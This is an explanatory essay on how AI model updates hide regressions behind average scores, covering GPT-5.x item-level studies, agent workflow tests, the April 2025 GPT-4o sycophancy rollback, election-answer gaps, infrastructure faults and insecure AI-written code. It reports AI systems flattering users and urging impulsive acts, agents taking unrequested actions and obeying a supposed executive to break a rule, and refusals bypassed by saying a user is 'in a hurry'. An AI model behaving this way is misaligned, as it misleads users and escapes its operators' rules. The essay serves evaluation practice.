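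The measure came from 2020 research on image classification. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT, an early language model, and several successors. They trained the models on standard classification tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On one task, replacing BERT with a larger version raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of answers went from right to wrong, about eight times the gain.

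Xie and colleagues also retrained BERT, changing only the random numbers at the start. On another sentence-matching task, average accuracy was 86.03% both times, yet 4.17% of answers flipped from right to wrong, so the same share must have flipped from wrong to right. Almost any retraining therefore seems to change some individual answers, even when the developer has not traded one skill for another. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to larger language models and proposed a training method to reduce negative flips.

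Today's chat models can answer the same question differently each time, so if the old model gets a question right and the new one gets it wrong, the difference may be chance. To separate lasting changes from luck, a tester has to ask both models each question many times.

### Three GPT upgrades, question by question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied three OpenAI models that businesses can use through the API: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared each model with the next, and also GPT-5.4 with Sol, since customers can skip a version. They wanted to measure item-level regressions, which are individual test questions that the new model answers correctly less often than the old one, regardless of how the average score changed.

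The researchers first looked for tests that could show a change. A question that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, reveals nothing about an upgrade. They tried 30 questions from each of 11 public benchmarks and counted those on which at least one model was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Several popular benchmarks had too few. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, only 2 of the 30 questions qualified. The team settled on three benchmarks:

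- **SuperGPQA:** 500 graduate-level questions across many subjects.
- **Omni-MATH hard:** 100 olympiad mathematics problems.
- **IFBench:** 300 prompts with precise instructions that a program can check.

Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, each model answered all 900 questions 50 times, for 135,000 responses in total. Xu and Wu set reasoning effort to medium and changed only the model's name, to imitate a customer who switches models without changing the rest of the software.

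A question counted as reliably better or worse only if it met two criteria. First, the difference had to be statistically significant. The study used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven, and then the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% across many comparisons. Second, the share of correct answers had to change by at least 20 percentage points. A question that the old model got right 45 times out of 50 and the new model 30 times would count as a regression. A drop from 45 to 38 would not, because it is only 14 points.

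They classed a question as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and the remaining questions as inconclusive. They also tested the method by shuffling the model labels 1,000 times, so that any remaining difference was due to chance, and repeating the analysis each time. The analysis found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

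| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
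| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

On all three benchmarks, every upgrade made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. The clearest example is the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was a Pareto improvement by benchmark scores because all three averages rose, even though results got worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of individual questions. Every comparison still contained both gains and losses when the 20-point cut-off was changed to anywhere from 10 to 25 points.

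Asking each question once would have missed most of these losses. For each question and model, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random and looked for negative flips. Across the nine comparisons, they found 175, but only 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse. The full data contained 202 such regressions, so the single draw missed 115 of them.

Gains can also go mostly to the people who needed them least. The average score on SuperGPQA rose by 3.8 points from GPT-5.4 to Sol, but accuracy rose by 8.4 points on questions labelled easy in the benchmark, 2.7 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones. A customer who sends the model only hard questions would have seen almost no improvement.

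These percentages don't estimate how much will change for a typical customer. Xu and Wu deliberately picked benchmarks on which the models did neither perfectly nor very badly, so a firm with easy, routine requests might see fewer changes. The study tested one vendor's models on public benchmarks, with one prompt and one reply each time, so it can't show what happens in long conversations or in a company's own software. It also had no safety or security questions, so it doesn't measure safe handling, which made up anywhere from 10% to 80% of the total weight in the opening example.

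### A right answer in the wrong format

The fall in Sol's IFBench score was almost entirely due to formatting. The benchmark's program can check each answer in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring applies the same checks after tidying up surface formatting.

| Model | Strict score | Loose score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.3 |
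| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% | 9.0 |

Adding the gap to the strict score gives the loose score. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, but the loose score fell by only 0.04 points. Of each model's 15,000 answers, the number that were wrong for reasons other than format barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534, while the number with format failures rose from 771 to 1,352.

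A person reading these answers might not notice any decline, but a program that reads them automatically, like the accounting software that rejects "6 August 2026", would fail more often. The responses are the same in both cases, so the disagreement here comes from the rule for marking an answer correct, before anyone has chosen weights. Xu and Wu treat the strict score as the main one because their study is about software customers. A developer testing a chat app could reasonably choose the loose score, but if it reports only that one, its API customers will have no warning that the update may break their programs.

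### The same upgrade on business workflows

Most business agents look up records, apply company rules and change a database, as well as answering questions. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with Sol and Terra, a cheaper model in the GPT-5.6 family, on 711 such workflows. Toloka sells AI data and evaluation services, so it gains if customers conclude that public leaderboards are not enough. But it published a detailed account of its methods, including faults it found in its own grading.

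The tasks came from six areas, including airlines, restaurants and logistics. Each model attempted every task five times, and passed only if the database ended up exactly as a human expert had specified. Toloka averaged the results within each area, then weighted the six areas equally.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
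| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

At medium effort, Sol's success rate was 3.7 points lower than GPT-5.5's when each area had equal weight (95% confidence interval, 1.8 to 5.7 points lower). When each task had equal weight, it was 4.4 points lower. Sol did worse under both weightings, but the loss was smaller with equal weight for each area because that gave more weight to manufacturing, the only area in which Sol improved.

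Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in seven of eight comparisons on public tests of AI agents. Toloka argues that both results are right, because many public tests reward reaching a working solution, while its own tasks also require the agent to change nothing else. Toloka counted 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least four of five attempts and a GPT-5.6 model in at most one. In about a third of them, the newer model did too much, such as opening a second ticket after completing the task. In another quarter, it wrote a wrong value. In one travel cancellation, the model correctly calculated that the customer was owed $662 but refunded $697.

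There were also 30 large improvements. In one, GPT-5.5 had followed a supposed executive's instruction to break a rule about orders, and the newer model refused. A company with many such cases might welcome the upgrade, even though the average fell.

The comparison's one serious weakness is that Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and the GPT-5.6 models in July, so changes in how OpenAI ran its service could account for some of the difference. A general bias against newer models seems unlikely, because all eleven other upgrades that Toloka checked, from seven vendors, scored higher than their predecessors on the same tasks. The explanations for the failures are less certain than the pass rates, because Toloka used Claude Sonnet, a model from one of OpenAI's competitors, to review the 153 large changes and did not hide which model was which.

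It is also a strict way to grade, since one unnecessary ticket makes an otherwise perfect run a failure. Some businesses would accept having to delete a few extra tickets if the agent finished more work. The GPT-5.6 models still did worse when Toloka tried other scoring rules, including one that counted only unwanted changes and ignored omissions and wrong values.

### Heavy users and the long tail

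When a developer measures cost, an average can also hide large increases for a few users. Suppose 100 people each use the same number of tokens with an old model. With the new one, 95 of them use 10% fewer tokens and the other five use 2.9 times as many. The average stays the same, and the median, the figure for the person in the middle, falls by 10%. Statisticians call rare, extreme cases like those five users the long tail.

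OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Gizchina's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5.6 Sol Wants to Fix AI’s Biggest Cost Problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described Sol as 54% more token-efficient on complex programming tasks for agents. ChatGPT subscribers have usage limits, so a more efficient model should have let them do more work. Android Authority (2026) reported on July 13 that OpenAI was temporarily lifting its five-hour usage limit for several kinds of subscription, and that an executive had said further optimisations would give people 10% more usage.

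Some customers had the opposite experience. Schmalbach's *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5* compared two 14-day periods of work with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, each with about 1,700 sessions. The average session used 7.30 million tokens with GPT-5.5 and 16.45 million with Sol. The sessions involved different work, so part of the increase may have come from harder or longer jobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, another subscriber judged Sol clearly better than GPT-5.5 but found that it used either about as much of the usage limit or much more.

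On July 29, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, acknowledged the problem in a post on X. According to Xu and Wu, he said the team had focused on average and median usage before the launch and had missed cases in which long-tail usage was substantially higher. The post was about usage limits, not the quality of answers, but it was an unusually direct admission that a developer had relied on summary figures that left out the customers with the biggest problem.

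Xu and Wu also recorded the tokens in each request, which allows a comparison on identical prompts. The table shows the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol for the median request and for the 95th percentile, which only 5% of requests exceed.

| Benchmark | Median tokens | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 824 to 702 (−15%) | 2,767 to 2,244 (−19%) |
| Omni-MATH hard | 3,684 to 3,527 (−4%) | 8,751 to 9,128 (+4%) |
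| IFBench | 992 to 1,118 (+13%) | 3,339 to 5,613 (+68%) |

On the mathematics problems, the median request became slightly cheaper, while the most expensive requests became slightly more expensive. On IFBench, the median and the 95th percentile both rose, but the 95th percentile rose about five times as much in percentage terms. These tests used single questions, far shorter than Schmalbach's coding sessions, so they can't confirm a doubling. But the change in cost depended heavily on the task, so a customer with many requests like those in IFBench could pay more after an upgrade that saved someone else money.

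## How can a model pass its tests and still have become less safe?

If a model gets worse at something the evaluation suite does not test, every score may stay the same or rise. Closer analysis of the results would reveal a loss hidden by an average, but it cannot reveal this kind. The best-documented case is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, because OpenAI published a detailed account of what its tests had shown and why it launched the update anyway.

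### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have added to the sycophancy when they were put together.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

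Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the main training signal scores an honest reply 0.40 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.15 higher. When the scores are added, the honest reply still leads by 0.25 with any one new signal and by 0.10 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, so training begins to favour flattery. A team that tested the new signals one at a time would miss this reversal.

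OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, including those of its behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made them part of its release process.

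The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model trained this way should get good ratings whether its replies have become more useful or only more pleasing.

OpenAI chose to trust good scores over a few testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and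 that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Besides flattering people, this model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, especially for people's mental health, but its safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users. For example, someone might write late at night that they will resign in the morning without another job, and the model might call the plan brave. A test built around malicious requests would miss this because the user has no bad intentions and the reply contains no dangerous information.

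In a New York Times investigation, also published by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem, unless the team raised it outside the formal tests. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, management approved the release to prioritise engagement, and the older version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

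Besides making behaviour a possible reason to block a launch, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. It also said it would improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behaviour, and would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The new sycophancy tests should make a repeat of this failure less likely but would do little to catch other kinds of failure.

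### Same scores, different behaviour

Good offline scores could not rule out a problem like this, because models that do equally well on test examples from the same source as their training data may still behave differently in other conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many such models.

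The researchers compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. In a toy version, a model has two internal quantities, a and b. The test suite measures only a + b, while the model's tendency to flatter is a − b. A model with a = 5 and b = 5 and a model with a = 9 and b = 1 both score 10 on the suite, but the first has a tendency to flatter of 0 and the second has 8. Repeating the suite would not distinguish them, because the sums are equal. The developer would need a test that depends on a − b.

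D'Amour and colleagues looked for this by training the same models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. They made 50 versions of ResNet-50, a program that identifies what is in a picture. On the standard test, the average accuracy was 75.9%, and the standard deviation (a measure of how much the versions differed) was only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The two scores were at most weakly related, so picking the version with the best standard score would not reliably have found one that handled pixelated pictures well.

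Language models showed the same pattern. The team made 100 versions of BERT for working out whom a pronoun refers to, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then tried sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, one of them described by profession. The wording settled the answer, so the pronoun's gender should not have mattered. For each version, they measured how much gender affected its answers and correlated this with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions had picked up much more of the stereotype than others, a difference barely visible in their accuracy scores.

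These models are small by today's standards, and the study compared repeated training runs rather than updates. But an update usually changes the data and the reward signals as well as the random numbers, so it can alter untested behaviour in more ways. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that warmth training in newer models raised error rates on medical questions while barely changing most models' benchmark scores. The 2020 study's results also suggest that developers can train for the right behaviour on untested cases without giving up accuracy on the standard test.

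Underspecification explains OpenAI's offline results better than its A/B result. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from cases in which a fault improves the score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it predict the doctors' diagnoses, but they would be absent when the program examined a new patient. Flattery may similarly have improved the A/B result by making people more likely to approve of a reply. If so, adding more users to the test would have measured their approval more precisely, but not whether the replies were better.

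### What a test suite can leave out

The tests did not cover sycophancy. Tests can also miss problems in behaviours they do cover if they are run with the wrong people or in the wrong conditions.

| What is missing | Documented case |
|---|---|
| A behaviour | Sycophancy in GPT-4o |
| A user group | Voters asking questions in Spanish |
| A setting, such as a long conversation or another interface | Election questions through an API or after repeated prompting |
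| The production system | Faults in the servers running Claude |
| A consequence for failing | OpenAI's tests of hallucination and deception in early 2025 |

Elections are a good example of users and settings that tests can miss. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Gardner (2026) explains in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took questions from popular Google searches and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. The study did not compare old and new versions of each service, so it can reveal gaps in test coverage but not regressions.

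In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish. About 32% of the Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Spanish speakers were therefore more than twice as likely to get no usable answer. This does not mean they received more false information, and a refusal is safer than a wrong deadline. An overall average could easily hide this difference. If one question in ten were in Spanish, the combined rate would be 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 32 = 15.8%, less than two points above the English rate.

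Reporting results separately for each group solves this problem only if the test suite includes enough examples from each. D'Amour and colleagues compared results by skin type for ten versions of a program that identifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for one type, which made up about a fifth of the test images. For the rarest type they analysed, which had only 109 images, chance could easily have produced the variation.

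### A different interface or a longer conversation

In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

McQue (2026) covered the problem for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The companies' replies raised the question of what the study had measured. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, Anthropic said that part of the research used an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said that Claude's API and web answers were comparable, but it had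 made that comparison internally, so the matter is not settled. If Anthropic is right, Claude's app was more accurate than the study suggests, but voters using another company's product built on the API might still have received the worse answers.

Test results can depend heavily on which interface is tested. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated systems, questioned Google's Gemini through its API before German state elections in 2024. The answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the votes in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60% before the vote in Brandenburg. In a browser, the Gemini chatbot blocked election questions very effectively, so ordinary users should not have seen these errors. Testing only the browser version would not have shown how often the underlying model was wrong.

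A developer's own tests may also measure something slightly different from what users need. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. The company took this as evidence that people would consistently get up-to-date information. But a model can find an old page or misread a current one, so it can search often and still give many wrong answers. The outside study may have used newer models, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

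Elections are also easy to undertest because most people rarely ask about them. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.51% of US conversations in Anthropic's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. A test suite of 1,000 randomly chosen US conversations would contain about five of these, and probably none in which a Spanish speaker asked about a registration deadline.

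Tests can also leave out conversations in which the user keeps pushing. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. A test with one prompt per conversation would have recorded only refusals.

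Bot Mutiny cautions that NPR used few prompts and that it is unclear how often real voters would see such answers. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately sought a particular response. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists were based on criteria in the prompts, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. It had also updated the default instructions in its Claude app to improve answers to such requests. Businesses that use the API with their own instructions would not automatically get that change.

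### Faults in the servers

Even a thorough test of a model does not test the computers that deliver its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and offers it through its own services and those of Amazon and Google. Each route needs its own adjustments, but users should get equally good answers from all of them.

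| Fault | What happened | Models affected | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
| Output corruption | English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Token selection | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25–26 | September 4–12 |

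The token-selection fault shows how a server can damage an answer even when the model works properly. At each step, Claude assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the likely candidates. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a 97% probability after "The capital of France is" and the software drops "Paris" from the list, it has to choose among tokens that share the remaining 3%. The actual fault came and went depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

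The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the first.

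This would have been hard to detect with a general benchmark. If misdirecting a request made a wrong answer 20 percentage points more likely, the average score would have fallen by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were misdirected. At 16%, it would have fallen by 3.2 points, but only in a test that used the same routing system as customers' requests.

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then released them to a small group first. These checks missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step may not lead to a wrong final answer. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone badly. Because the three faults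 overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints spiked on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

In response, Anthropic developed tests that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It described the faults as a loss of quality and did not mention harm. But refusals and warnings reach users through the same servers as other responses, so the same kind of fault could affect safety.

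### Changes to the product around the model

In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained that the model had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. None of them affected the API, so testing the same models through the API would not have found the problem.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared to freeze. Anthropic knew from internal tests that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

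On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to save users money when they resumed a coding session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and used its tools oddly. The fault got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions resumed after such a break, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

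On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. In several weeks of internal testing, none of its evaluations had shown a regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

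The length limit is perhaps the clearest example here of a gap in the tests, because Anthropic found a hidden loss in performance just by running a broader suite. It has since promised to run a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets. Prompt changes would be easy to overlook in a release process designed for new models, yet the two sentences that set this limit lowered the performance of two models.

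### When a bad result has no consequences

A developer can also measure a problem and still release the model because its process doesn't require it to stop. In early 2025, OpenAI could have released a model on schedule even if it had done worse on the company's tests of hallucination and deception.

The testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, but OpenAI had likewise not decided in advance what it would do if their impressions conflicted with the quantitative results. In a blog post about OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake seemed to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks. That is a fair criticism of this launch, though one tester's vague discomfort should not automatically override all other evidence. Here, the testers were commenting on behaviour that the other tests did not measure, which was a good reason to investigate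 before launching. OpenAI might have been able to measure that behaviour with a quick set of prompts in which users proposed bad ideas.

### Were the gaps obvious only in hindsight?

Developers have a reasonable defence for some missing tests, but it doesn't work well for sycophancy. Before a release, they face an enormous list of things that might go wrong, most of which won't, and the test that would have caught a failure is easy to name once the failure has happened.

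The February 12 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published more than two months before the update, included the rule "Don't be sycophantic," according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Some AI experts were shocked that the company had not fully tested ChatGPT for it, according to the New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI could have found this gap by checking that each of its own rules had a test.

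*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, uses the GPT-4o update as an example of a gap between those rules and a model's behavior. Testers can start from a written rule, but they still have to decide what counts as breaking it. Sycophancy is a matter of degree, and the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic to some degree. If OpenAI had tested only whether the new model was more sycophantic than the old one, it might have caught the April update but continued to accept a model that flattered people too much.

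The argument that a problem was obvious only in hindsight is stronger for Anthropic's token-selection fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault. It would be unfair to expect anyone to have written a test for that exact sequence. But Anthropic could have foreseen that something in a complicated system of servers would eventually break, and a developer can monitor the answers customers receive without knowing what the next fault will be.

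The bug in resumed Claude Code sessions falls somewhere in between. The change applied only to sessions idle for more than an hour, so the obvious test was several turns of work after a long break. Even that test might have missed the fault, because the display change hid it when Anthropic tested the public version.

Foreseeing a type of problem is also much easier than testing every form it could take. Suppose a developer wants to check 50 rules in ten languages, through three interfaces, and in both short and long conversations. That makes 3,000 combinations, and testing each with 100 prompts would require 300,000 conversations for every candidate model. The developer could run many of these automatically, but people would still need to check that the prompts were realistic and the grading was sound in all ten languages. It is therefore harder to excuse having no test for a published rule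 than failing to test that rule in one language, on one interface, at the end of a long conversation.

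## Why are security regressions especially easy to miss?

Users exposed many of the problems described so far. People noticed within days that GPT-4o was flattering them, and Claude Code users complained when the model kept forgetting things. Users are much less likely to notice a security regression. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a program that has one usually works well for everyone else, so its users may rate it highly for months. The flaw causes harm only when someone exploits it, and neither an ordinary quality test nor a small A/B test is likely to include an attacker.

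*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports file archives. The model wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, and it found and fixed a bug in how the program handled damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because the way it read uploaded files let those files do more than supply data. Someone importing ordinary files would have seen nothing wrong.

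Some vulnerabilities even look like improvements. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a password check that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The secure version runs a dummy check even when an account has no usable password, so that the response time reveals nothing. Claude's version skipped that step, so it would have done better on a speed test, but the difference in timing could reveal which usernames exist.

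Security also covers the safety of what a model produces, especially code, and the model's resistance to people who try to manipulate it. Developers have to test for both, because a model could write secure code and still follow a malicious instruction in an email.

### Scoring the same code for function and security

Testers can score a program separately on whether it works and whether it withstands an attack. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing the server side of web applications, which has to handle requests from strangers. Its 392 tasks combined 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct program 62% of the time. On average, the researchers could successfully attack about half of the correct programs that each model wrote.

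Zhao and colleagues built a second benchmark, SusVibes, from features in open-source Python projects that programmers had first written insecurely and later repaired. For each of 186 tasks, they took the project as it was before the repair, removed the feature, and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the risk. On average, each task had 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests. They confirmed that the insecure code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both.

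The agent that most often produced working code combined Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of tasks but were both working and secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. That proportion can't be generalized to all AI-written code, because every task was one where a human programmer had already introduced a vulnerability.

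### Have newer models closed the gap?

Zhao and colleagues also compared two generations of Google's Gemini. In the table, the figure for code that "works but is vulnerable" is the difference between the two scores.

| Framework | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
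| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 39.7% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9% | 6.5% | 28.4% |

Google could truthfully have said that the newer model wrote a greater number of secure solutions in every framework, even though it also wrote two to three times as many vulnerable ones. A customer who accepted any code that worked would have added more vulnerabilities to their product after the upgrade.

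The tasks that only the newer model could solve may also have been harder to solve securely. To allow for this, the researchers looked at tasks that all the models in a comparison had solved. On those tasks, the average share of secure solutions across frameworks fell from 30.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. This is only weak evidence of a regression, because the shared sets were small (Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 24 and 37 tasks in each framework) and the newer model did better with SWE-agent.

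A much larger study, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It tested 32 models from seven developers on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each. In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. Among OpenAI's flagships, GPT-4o wrote code that worked but was vulnerable in about 30% of attempts, compared with about 10% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

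Whether Gemini's code became more secure depends on how one counts. The share of all attempts that produced working but vulnerable programs barely changed, from about 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the newer model wrote far more programs that worked, so the vulnerable share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%.

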